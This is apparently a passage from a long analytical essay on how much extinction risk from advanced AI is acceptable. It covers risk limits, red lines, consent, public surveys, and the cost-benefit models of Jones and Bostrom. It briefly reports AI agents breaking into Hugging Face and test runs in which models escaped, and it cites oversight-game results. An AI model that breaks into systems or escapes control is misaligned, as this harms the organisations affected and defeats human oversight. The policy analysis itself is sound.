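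The nuclear starting point is less well supported. Tanit Koch, a columnist for The New World, reports that Russell uses a meltdown risk of one in a million a year, but the American target for severe core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Russell also treats extinction as only 10 to 100 times less tolerable than a meltdown, though it would kill vastly more people. His limit allows 80 expected deaths a year in a population of 8 billion and is about 8,000 times looser than the British industrial limit extended to extinction, so it looks extremely strict only in comparison with the forecasts for AI.

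According to Koch, Russell wants companies to have to show before deployment that the risk of losing control is below a strictly defined limit. Russell has also urged governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", NDTV reported, so extinction would have a stricter limit than lesser disasters.

### The Compton constant

In 2025 Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who had earlier questioned the collider arguments, proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a highly advanced AI. The name refers to Arthur Compton and the disputed three-in-a-million limit for the first atomic test. Tegmark's proposal does not include a limit, so a company could calculate a 20% probability and still continue development. He hoped that if several companies published such figures, governments would find the political will to agree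 on safety rules. He estimated the probability at over 90% for a race to build AI that matches people at most tasks.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which Tegmark wrote with Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni, shows how part of the calculation might work. It treats oversight as a game between a weaker AI and the stronger one it supervises, and rates both on the Elo scale used in chess. When the stronger AI was rated 400 points higher, the estimated success rate of oversight was about 52% in a debating game and below 14% in three others, one of which involved finding hidden flaws in code. Losing such a game is very different from losing control of the world, so someone would still have to estimate how often the first would lead to the second.

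### Using risk limits to set capability limits

A company can't tell whether it is under a numerical limit until it has estimated its risk. Koessler and colleagues built their proposal around this difficulty, comparing risk thresholds with two substitutes, the computing power used to train a model and the model's capabilities. Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor guide to danger. Capabilities are a better guide, but they leave out how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

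They argue that risk thresholds are more principled because such thresholds concern the harm itself. A company that measures risk in expected deaths can apply the same standard to cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas two capability thresholds that look equally strict may allow very different amounts of harm. A regulator who limits risk also doesn't have to prescribe safety measures that may soon be outdated.

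The drawback is that the estimates are unreliable. There is little data from past incidents, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which understand their models, and governments, which hold the intelligence on terrorists and on society's weak points. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to be used mainly to help set capability thresholds.

In a hypothetical example, a regulator requires the chance of a model enabling a mass-casualty biological attack to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. Analysts trace how such an attack could happen and judge that a model able to guide a novice through most of the work would raise the chance to 1 in 2,000. They judge that strict access controls would stop nine in ten of these attacks, reducing the chance to 1 in 20,000. An AI company then sets its capability threshold at the ability to guide a novice through most of the work,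 and must have the access controls in place before any model crosses it. Staff can test for this ability without re-estimating the risk each time.

Koessler and colleagues also see a direct role for risk thresholds, but for now they want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them. A company that exceeded its limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the project. It might also have to run deeper tests with outside evaluators. As estimates become more reliable, the limits could govern decisions more directly.

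Deriving a capability threshold from a risk estimate works best for misuse, where analysts can study each stage of an attack. Nobody knows how to convert a level of capability into a probability of extinction through loss of control, so a threshold for that risk would be about as uncertain as the estimate behind it.

It also matters whether a limit applies to each source of risk or to all of them together. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers in a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, about the same as the three combined. If Russell's limit covers all AI and, for illustration, ten developers share it equally, each may impose a risk of only 1 in a billion a year.

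Copying another industry's limit would not settle what level of risk is acceptable for AI, because those limits vary widely by industry and country. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that capability thresholds remain the usual criterion in frontier AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance in numbers. That developer had defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but had not stated the maximum probability of such harm it would accept.

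### Intolerable risks and red lines

Some proposals rule out certain risks or actions. Jackson and colleagues trace this approach to arms control, where treaties ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines instead of managing their risks. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI developers promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. Companies could define these thresholds in terms of risks, capabilities or safeguards, and most of the thresholds defined since then have been qualitative or based on capabilities. Jackson and colleagues say that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" for someone building a biological weapon identifies a real danger but is too vague to enforce consistently.

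*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, written at Berkeley, accepts some of this vagueness and advises developers to aim for thresholds that are "good, not perfect". Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, also tell developers to set thresholds. They quote NIST guidance that where "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should stop safely until the risks can be managed. The guidance gives no probability at which a risk counts as "present", so it could apply to every frontier model or to none, depending on how strictly it is read.

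One remedy is to convert the phrases into probabilities. Jackson and colleagues describe how a Bayesian network that represents attackers, defences and a model's abilities can be used to calculate the chance that harm exceeds a set level. Crossing that level could trigger an audit or a pause. But the standard form of these networks can't represent feedback, such as attackers adapting to new defences. The number of estimates needed also grows quickly, because an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of their 1,024 combinations.

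A red line avoids most of this by forbidding a specific act or ability. Fortune (2023) reported that Russell wanted governments around the world to set a series of red lines. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began in September 2025, asked governments to agree on some by the end of 2026. Suppose one prohibited AI systems from breaking into another organisation's computers. An inspector could check for violations without estimating any probability, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would plainly have been one.

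People recognised the attack as a violation only after it had happened. A red line against extinction would be useless if inspectors could detect only the final act, so governments would have to forbid earlier steps that people can survive and investigate. Setting a red line also leaves open how sure a developer must be that its model will not cross it. Anthropic's review found three escapes in 141,000 test runs, and someone has to decide whether a rate like that is low enough.

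### Objections to a very low limit

A risk limit may mean little if nobody can check whether it has been met. No current method could distinguish an extinction risk of 1 in 100 million from one of 1 in a million, so if a developer claimed to meet Russell's limit and a critic disagreed, no test could settle the dispute.

Defenders of Russell's limit can reply that crude risk estimates are enough when they are far above the limit. Published estimates of AI risk exceed it by factors of thousands to a million, and a developer who bears the burden of proof can't use the uncertainty to justify proceeding. This reply works as long as the gap stays large, but if safeguards improved enormously, the limit would give little help in deciding when they had become good enough.

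A very low limit may also amount to a ban. In the earlier hypothetical example, a 0.1% chance that the safety argument was flawed contributed a risk of 1 in 100,000 by itself, a thousand times Russell's limit. Developers are unlikely to do much better soon for a system powerful enough to cause extinction.

Russell would probably not mind if his limit amounted to a ban. In October 2025 he joined more than 800 people in signing a letter that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. His limit would still permit systems that clearly lack the ability to kill everyone, which includes most of the AI now in use. But a limit that no developer can meet is a ban on the systems it covers, and anyone who proposes one should defend it as a ban and justify what people would lose by it.

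Another objection to the asteroid comparison is that asteroids are a tiny part of the danger humanity already faces, and AI might reduce the rest, for example by helping to stop pandemics. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. The other 2 points correspond to a yearly risk of about 1 in 3,700. A limit equal to all of this non-AI risk would be about 27,000 times looser than Russell's.

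These forecasts also count against the objection. If AI removed every other risk at once, it would lower the total risk by 2100 by 2 percentage points but add 3. Ord's estimates, as the same paper gives them, lead to a similar result, with about 10 points of risk from AI and 7 from everything else.

Gambling on AI looks better over longer periods. A one-time 10% chance of extinction that ended a background risk of 1 in 3,700 a year would break even after about 390 years, or after more than ten million years if the only other danger were Russell's natural background. Both figures assume the alternative is never building advanced AI. If a twenty-year delay halved the 10% risk, it would reduce the risk from AI by 5 percentage points while adding about 0.5 points of background risk. AI's potential to reduce other dangers is therefore a reason to build it eventually, but only a weak reason to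 build it before it is safe.

### Who has agreed to the risk

Jacob Coxon's resignation post accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", Axios reported. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell compared the companies' race to Russian roulette, according to Fortune (2026). Both complaints are about consent as well as the odds. Someone who points a revolver at a stranger and pulls the trigger has done wrong even if the chamber is empty, whether or not the shooter stands to win a prize.

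A rule against imposing any risk without consent would forbid almost everything, including driving. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a more workable rule, under which people have a right not to have others expose them to risk, but an exposure can be acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Drivers endanger each other, but nearly all of them gain from roads. AI development meets this condition less well. A farmer in Malawi bears the same risk of extinction as a shareholder in an AI company, with no influence over the decision and perhaps a much smaller share of the gains. The case for imposing that risk would be stronger if developers could show that cures and cheaper goods would reach the farmer too.

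Consent is a recognised criterion in risk management, and Koessler and colleagues list it alongside reducing risk as far as practicable. They observe that risk thresholds draw mainly on a different principle, the general welfare, because they count harms regardless of who agreed to them. Regulators can partly correct for this by setting stricter limits for people who can't easily leave, as American rules for oil and gas facilities do for people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

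Future people can't consent to anything done now, including climate policy and the storage of nuclear waste. Many people think that deciding whether anyone else ever lives calls for more caution than a choice affecting only people now alive, though some might argue that extinction wrongs no future people, since they would never exist.

Asking whether future people would consent to the risk doesn't help much. They would exist only if humanity had survived, so they might well approve of the gamble even if the odds had been bad.

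### Whether a vote could replace consent

Governments regularly impose risks on people who voted against them, by building roads and power stations and sometimes by going to war. Requiring everyone's agreement would let any one person block AI development. It would also let any one person block a halt, since a halt would burden people who had not agreed to it. Some collective procedure is therefore unavoidable, and a democratic one has a better claim to legitimacy than a company's board.

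The usual reasons for accepting the result of a vote apply less well to extinction risk. The losing side in an election can normally try to reverse the decision later, but nobody could reverse extinction. A national vote would also exclude most of the people at risk. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American decision would leave out the other 96%. An agreement among many governments would cover far more people, although some of those governments are not democratic.

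The people who do vote also need to know what they are authorising. American nuclear regulators consulted the public when they set their safety goals, and AI regulators could do the same. The ban proposed in the October 2025 letter would stay in place until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

### What risk the public would accept

The most direct evidence is a survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation (Noetel, 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*). Given the choice, 80% supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a fifty-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives.

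These answers suggest that the public wants far less risk than many experts expect AI to bring. They support Russell's limit less clearly. If half refused the 1% gamble, up to half may have been willing to take it, and a 1% chance is a million times the risk that Russell would allow in a year. The answers are also hypothetical. Respondents gave up nothing by agreeing to a ten-year delay, and they were judging catastrophe in general, not only extinction. Noetel helped to run the survey and favours stronger regulation.

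American surveys are mixed. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned interviews with 2,000 adults in September and October 2025. Two-thirds thought that advanced AI developed without proper safeguards was likely to cause significant harm to humanity, and the institute saw a clear gap between what the public wants and what the leading companies are aiming for. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5% of Americans rejected the view that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, and that 35.6% thought it would be irresponsible not to create it. Those questions were about AI in general, so a person could support AI and still oppose superintelligence.

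People who think AI is likely to cause extinction don't necessarily treat it as a priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026. In the poll, 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction left AI off their list. They may feel powerless, or they may not have meant the answer very literally. Either way, leaving AI off the list is poor evidence that they consent to the risk.

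### Risks that people take again and again

*On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that anyone who accepts a single small risk of extinction for a large benefit will later have equally good reasons to accept another, and then another, until one of the gambles fails. Promising to stop later does not help, because people can keep postponing the stopping point. The post concludes that they must refuse the risk now.

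The argument's arithmetic is correct for any constant yearly risk, but the size of the risk determines how long it takes for extinction to become nearly certain.

| Constant yearly risk | Extinction 50% likely within | Extinction 99% likely within |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 460 years |
| 0.1% | 690 years | 4,600 years |
| 1 in a million | 690,000 years | 4.6 million years |
| 1 in 100 million (Russell's limit) | 69 million years | 460 million years |

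Even under Russell's limit, extinction eventually becomes nearly certain, but so far in the future that it hardly matters to a decision today. The near-certainty of eventual extinction is therefore no reason to refuse every risk now, though it is a strong reason not to let a risk of 1% a year continue.

The step from one gamble to endless gambles is the weak part of the argument. People can accept a risk once and refuse the next, or insist that each risk be much smaller than the last. They have a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the risks fall fast enough that their sum stays finite. A risk that starts at 1% and halves every year meets this condition. Risks of 1%, 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on also keep falling, but their sum grows without limit, so extinction eventually becomes nearly certain.

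The post allows two exceptions, for cases where AI might lower the total risk of extinction and where refusing it might lead to something worse than extinction, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. A commenter also replies that a company building advanced AI hopes a safe and powerful AI would end the draws from the urn altogether, rather than be one more draw. Freitas Groff similarly distinguishes yearly risks, such as asteroid impacts, from the risk from a single event, such as the creation of a new technology.

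The objection from repetition doesn't apply to a risk that is taken only once. For that to happen, whoever succeeded would have to prevent others from taking the same gamble, and the AI would have to stay safe as people copied and improved it. So far development has looked more like a series, with several companies each training one model after another, and any of them could describe its next model as the last dangerous step. Taking a 10% risk only once also keeps the total from growing but doesn't reduce it below 10%.

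## Weighing extinction risk against benefits

Cost-benefit analysis, unlike fixed limits such as Russell's, takes into account what people would gain by taking the risk. On this approach, a society should accept a risk of extinction only if the expected value of going ahead is higher than that of the best alternative. The acceptable risk depends on how good success would be, what the alternative is and whose lives count. Published answers range from almost zero to any risk short of certain extinction.

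### The break-even rule

Let U1 be the value of the future if advanced AI succeeds, and U0 the value of the best alternative. Set the value of extinction at zero. If going ahead carries a probability p of extinction, its expected value is (1 − p) × U1, so it beats the alternative only if (1 − p) × U1 is greater than U0. Rearranging gives

p < 1 − U0/U1

The break-even extinction risk is 50% if success would make the future twice as valuable as the alternative, and about 1% if success would make it only 1% better.

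The best alternative to building advanced AI now is often to build it later rather than never. Suppose a future without advanced AI is worth 100, a successful one with it is worth 200, and extinction is worth 0. If the only choice is between now and never, an extinction risk of up to 50% is acceptable. But if people can also wait for better safeguards, and waiting is worth 190 after allowing for the delay and the remaining risk, going ahead now is justified only if the risk is below 5%.

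### Why wealth justifies less risk than longer life

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, applied this rule in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his main model, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. The acceptable risk depends on how much people benefit from becoming richer, which Jones describes with a standard formula for utility, or wellbeing:

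u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here c is consumption, with today's American average set at 1, and ū is a constant that makes life better than death. The number γ (gamma) measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, and wellbeing has no upper limit because each doubling of consumption adds the same amount. When γ is above 1, wellbeing cannot exceed ū, however rich people become.

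Jones sets ū using the value Americans place on their lives. A typical figure of $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left comes to $250,000 a year, about six times average consumption. If γ is 2, ū is 7 and today's wellbeing is 6, so even infinite wealth would raise wellbeing by only a sixth. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever, the break-even risk for infinite wealth would be 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. But people would grow richer without AI too, which lowers the figure to 7.1%.

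| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The top row is close to the case without an upper limit. If γ is 1 or less, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite wealth. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that a large economic literature uses values above 1.

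Longer lives make a much bigger difference in the lower rows. Jones supposes that AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With γ at 2, this raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%, whereas replacing 10% growth with infinite wealth raises it only to 7.1%. Extra consumption matters less as a person gets richer, but an extra year of life is worth as much as the year before it. Jones describes medical gains and extinction risk as "in the same units" because both change a person's chance of being alive.

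The answer is also very sensitive to the size of the risk. In a simpler model, people choose how many years to run an AI that produces 10% growth and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. With γ at 1, they should run it for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, which makes them 57% richer and carries a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should not run it at either value of γ. Jones chose the 1% and 2% for illustration, and published estimates of AI risk differ by far more than a factor of two.

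Jones acknowledges two limitations that could make the results too permissive. The model leaves out the possibility of waiting while safety improves, and it treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, which many people would reject. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added the option of pausing, and corrected code for that model shows that some pause is best in certain cases.

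### How much to spend on lowering the risk

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of that, or $100,000 per person. This is more than a year's US economic output (GDP) per person, about $85,000. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when facing a risk of death of about 0.3%.

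The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk, and real spending may remove only part of it. In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for some years, after which the danger either strikes or passes. If each person spends x on safety, the remaining risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0 × e^(−αx)

The inherent risk is δ0, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and α measures how effectively spending reduces it. People should spend on safety until another dollar of it is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption.

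In the baseline case, the inherent risk is 1% and arrives in ten years. Spending could remove at most half of this risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade.

| Case | Best spending per year, share of GDP | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Inherent risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
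| Inherent risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| As many future people count as are alive now | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran a Monte Carlo analysis, repeating the calculation 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. He varied the inherent risk from 0% to 2%, the removable share of that risk from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, along with how effective the spending is and when the danger arrives. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, or roughly $6,900 per American. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When Jones let the inherent risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP.

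The runs with zero spending combine a small risk with safety measures that don't work well. Spending is worthwhile only if

ξ × T × W > 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and W is what eliminating the removable risk would be worth, measured in years of GDP. The baseline gives about 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the inherent risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3, and people should spend nothing. They should also spend nothing if the inherent risk were 1% but the money worked only a fifth as well.

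Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a given amount of money removes, so the 8.1% figure depends heavily on the ranges Jones chose. His broader conclusion that society is very likely spending too little is better supported. Most of his runs support substantial spending, even though they count only the interests of people now alive.

Even at the best level of spending, people would still need the break-even rule, or some other acceptance criterion, to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. In the baseline case, they spend nearly a sixth of their income on safety for ten years and still face a 0.67% chance of extinction, or about 54 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people.

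### Bostrom's comparison of life-years

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought wide attention to the danger of AI, reaches a very high break-even figure by a simpler route. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he measures value in years of life for people now living. The average person has about 40 years left. With superintelligence, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The break-even risk is then

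1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

Bostrom points out that the alternative to superintelligence is not safe either, since 170,000 people die every day. He therefore rejects Russell and others' comparison with Russian roulette, and compares humanity to a heart patient who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would still be 33%. If it also made life twice as good, the break-even risk would be 67%.

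The 97% applies only to a choice between now and never. Bostrom also considers waiting while safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Each year of waiting improves the odds, but some people die before they can benefit. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m1 the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which the extinction risk shrinks. Rearranging Bostrom's formula shows that the best time to launch is when the extinction risk has fallen to

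(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

Bostrom sets m0 at 2.5%, which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life.

| Yearly fall in extinction risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
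| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31, but a commenter noticed that his formula gives the higher number.)

People may also care less about years in the distant future. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, the now-or-never figure falls from 97% to about 44%. With the risk at 50% and falling by 1% a year, the same discounting raises the best wait from zero to 29 years.

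In his more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. In many cases the best plan is to reach that point quickly, then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

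The timing model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. At its constant death rate of 2.5% a year, 39% of the people now alive would die within 20 years. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of humanity a year, or roughly 15% over 20 years, because most people alive today are fairly young. With 0.8% in the formula and the risk falling by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 6%, not 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is roughly a decade instead of eight months. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, which would shorten the wait a little.

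### Replies to Bostrom

Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations and what he calls "arcane" matters, such as whether digital minds have moral status. Most of the published criticism concerns the omission of future generations and the use of life-years to measure what people want.

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, commenting on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objected that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a count of life-years leaves out both wishes. The mathematician Olle Häggström similarly doubted, in *Full speed ahead!*, that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. The Australian survey described earlier supports them. Half the respondents refused a 1% risk for a package that included 20 more years of life, while Bostrom's formula would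 justify a 33% risk for the 20 years alone.

Bostrom accepts that few people would bet their life on a coin toss to double their remaining years, and one of his models adjusts for this reluctance. The adjustment is small, so it changes the best launch date only modestly.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think ethics is only about the interests of existing people, but that those interests may be one part of a more plausible view. He added that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. Another commenter cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people who were asked directly did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Habryka answered that caring less about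 future people is very different from not caring about them at all.

Even a little concern for future generations changes the result considerably. One commenter reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for them. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait before launch rose from eight months to 11 years, which lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. These people would still expect to live another 1,008 years.

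Other commenters questioned the alternatives that Bostrom compares, because medicine might greatly extend lives without superintelligence, and people would then have time to wait. Bostrom agrees. In one of his scenarios, where the risk starts at 80%, the best pause is about 6 years. If medicine had already cut death rates to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause would be 18 years, or 34 with a lower discount rate.

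A failed launch might also be worse than death, for example if a few powerful people used AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure has a value of −D instead of zero, the break-even risk becomes

(U1 − U0)/(U1 + D)

In the earlier example, where U0 is 100 and U1 is 200, the break-even risk would fall from 50% to 25% if failure were as bad as success is good, with a value of −200 rather than 0.

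Kulveit also expected people to quote the paper loosely as a case for speed. Clark (2026) did summarise it in *Import AI 445* under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", but added in a second line that slowing down might make sense at the very end.

### If future generations count

Bostrom's earlier work focused on future generations. He proposed the "maxipok" rule: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. In a 2013 paper that Häggström quotes, Bostrom valued cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point at more than 100 million lives. For the 8 billion people now alive, the same reduction saves about 80 lives in expectation, so nearly all the value comes from people who have not been born.

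To include future generations in the break-even rule, let F be the value of their lives, and suppose for now that it is the same with or without AI. The break-even risk becomes

(U1 − U0)/(U1 + F)

If the population stays at its present size, each further year of human history adds as many years of life as there are people alive today. With Bostrom's figures of 40 and 1,400 years, counting these future years of life lowers the break-even risk from 97% to about 12% if humanity would otherwise last 10,000 years, to 0.14% if it would last a million, and to about 1 in 700,000 if it would last a billion.

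These figures change greatly if AI would also improve the lives of future generations. In Jones's example, AI doubles the lifespan of everyone ever born. Without discounting, the break-even risk is then 50%, however many generations follow. It is above 90% in another version of his model, which puts more weight on the future and lets the population grow as death rates fall. If AI increases wealth but not lifespans, the acceptable risk instead falls towards zero as the discount rate does. Counting future people therefore makes a society more cautious only if those people could have a similar future without the risk from AI.

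A long wait could be justified if it only delays the benefits of AI. Waiting 20 years would deprive perhaps 15% of the people now alive of their chance at a much longer life, but 20 years is only 0.002% of a million-year future. For humanity's survival, the main drawback of waiting is that something else might cause extinction in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this background risk against the one-time risk from AI. Waiting makes sense as long as each year of safety research raises the chance of a safe launch by more than the background risk lowers it.

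If the background risk is 1 in 3,700 a year, as the Metaculus forecasts discussed earlier imply, the best time to launch depends heavily on whose interests count.

| Yearly fall in extinction risk from AI | Launch point for people now alive (Bostrom's model) | Launch point for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.26% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 0.04% |

If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, someone who cares only about humanity's survival should wait about 41 years.

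Maxipok does not always favour a long wait. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to accept, and the top row shows that slow safety progress can lead to that result. A higher background risk would also justify launching earlier. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell have argued that faster growth might improve humanity's chances by shortening a dangerous period of history.

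Critics object to how much maxipok could demand of people alive today. *Strong longtermism* is the view that effects on the far future matter most when people decide what to do. *Eigenism* (2026) objects that this view seems to require sacrificing people's urgent needs for a tiny reduction in the risk to populations a million years from now. Taken literally, Bostrom's 2013 figure would justify a policy that killed 50 million people to lower the risk of extinction by one in 100 million. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he felt "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians basing policy on such reasoning. A different objection, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), is that doubts about how likely an AI catastrophe is would also weaken the case for putting AI risk ahead of poverty and global health.

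Discounting would avoid these conclusions, but only by making future people count for almost nothing. At 3% a year, a life 500 years from now is worth less than a two-millionth of a life today. Discounting money makes sense because future people will probably be richer and need it less, but it is much harder to explain why a death should matter less because it happens later. People who reject both discounting and maxipok can give future generations some limited weight. In the rerun of Bostrom's model, even a small weight can lengthen the best wait by years.

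### When the gains and the risks fall on different people

Extinction would kill everyone, but the benefits of AI might be very unequal. Jones notes that poor people have more to gain from growth and so might accept more risk than rich people. The break-even risk is also higher for older people. If success added 20 years to every life, that risk would be 67% for someone with 10 years left and 22% for a child with 70 years left. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, including the old and the sick, favours an earlier launch.

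That argument assumes that the poor and the sick would receive the benefits. So do Jones's models, in which everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If AI did nothing for a farmer in Malawi, then for that farmer U1 would equal U0 and the acceptable risk would be zero.

The people deciding whether to build advanced AI may expect much larger gains than everyone else. Suppose success would triple the value of a shareholder's future but improve other people's by only 2% (invented numbers). The shareholder should accept an extinction risk of up to 67%, but the others only about 2%. Jones expects AI companies to impose huge costs on others, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. Binder warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce extinction risk, because selfish actors will take bigger gambles than would be best for humanity. For example,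 a technique that cut the risk from 80% to 60% could persuade this shareholder to go ahead.

Häggström wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and a favourable average outcome would not amount to their consent. Economists often defend projects that harm some people by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Nobody could pay compensation after an extinction, so developers would have to give people a guaranteed share of the benefits before taking the risk.

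## How companies and laws decide what is acceptable

In practice, the company that built a frontier model decides whether it goes ahead, without being bound by a fixed limit like Russell's or a formula like Jones's. It decides under a frontier safety framework, a document that the company writes and can change. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have since begun to require these frameworks from the largest developers, but have left most of the content to the companies.

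### From a named harm to a decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows how such a framework works. The company starts by naming a harm, such as chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It then sets a capability threshold, which for these weapons is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use them. Staff test new models for that ability. If a model has it, the company adds safeguards, including automatic filters on dangerous requests, rewards for outsiders who find ways past the filters, and protection against theft of the model's weights. Finally, someone judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

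Nobody has to write down a probability. For this threshold, Anthropic thinks a developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a model with all its safeguards raises the yearly chance of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 (invented numbers). The wording would let a reader call that increase significant because the risk has doubled, or insignificant because it has risen by only 1 in 10,000.

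Before the final step, companies also make judgements about what risk is acceptable. A company that sets a threshold accepts whatever risk comes from models below it, since the company requires no further safeguards for them. When test results are ambiguous, someone has to decide whether to treat the threshold as crossed.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They do not need approval from anyone outside the company. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and appoint some of its directors.

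### What Anthropic promised before 2026

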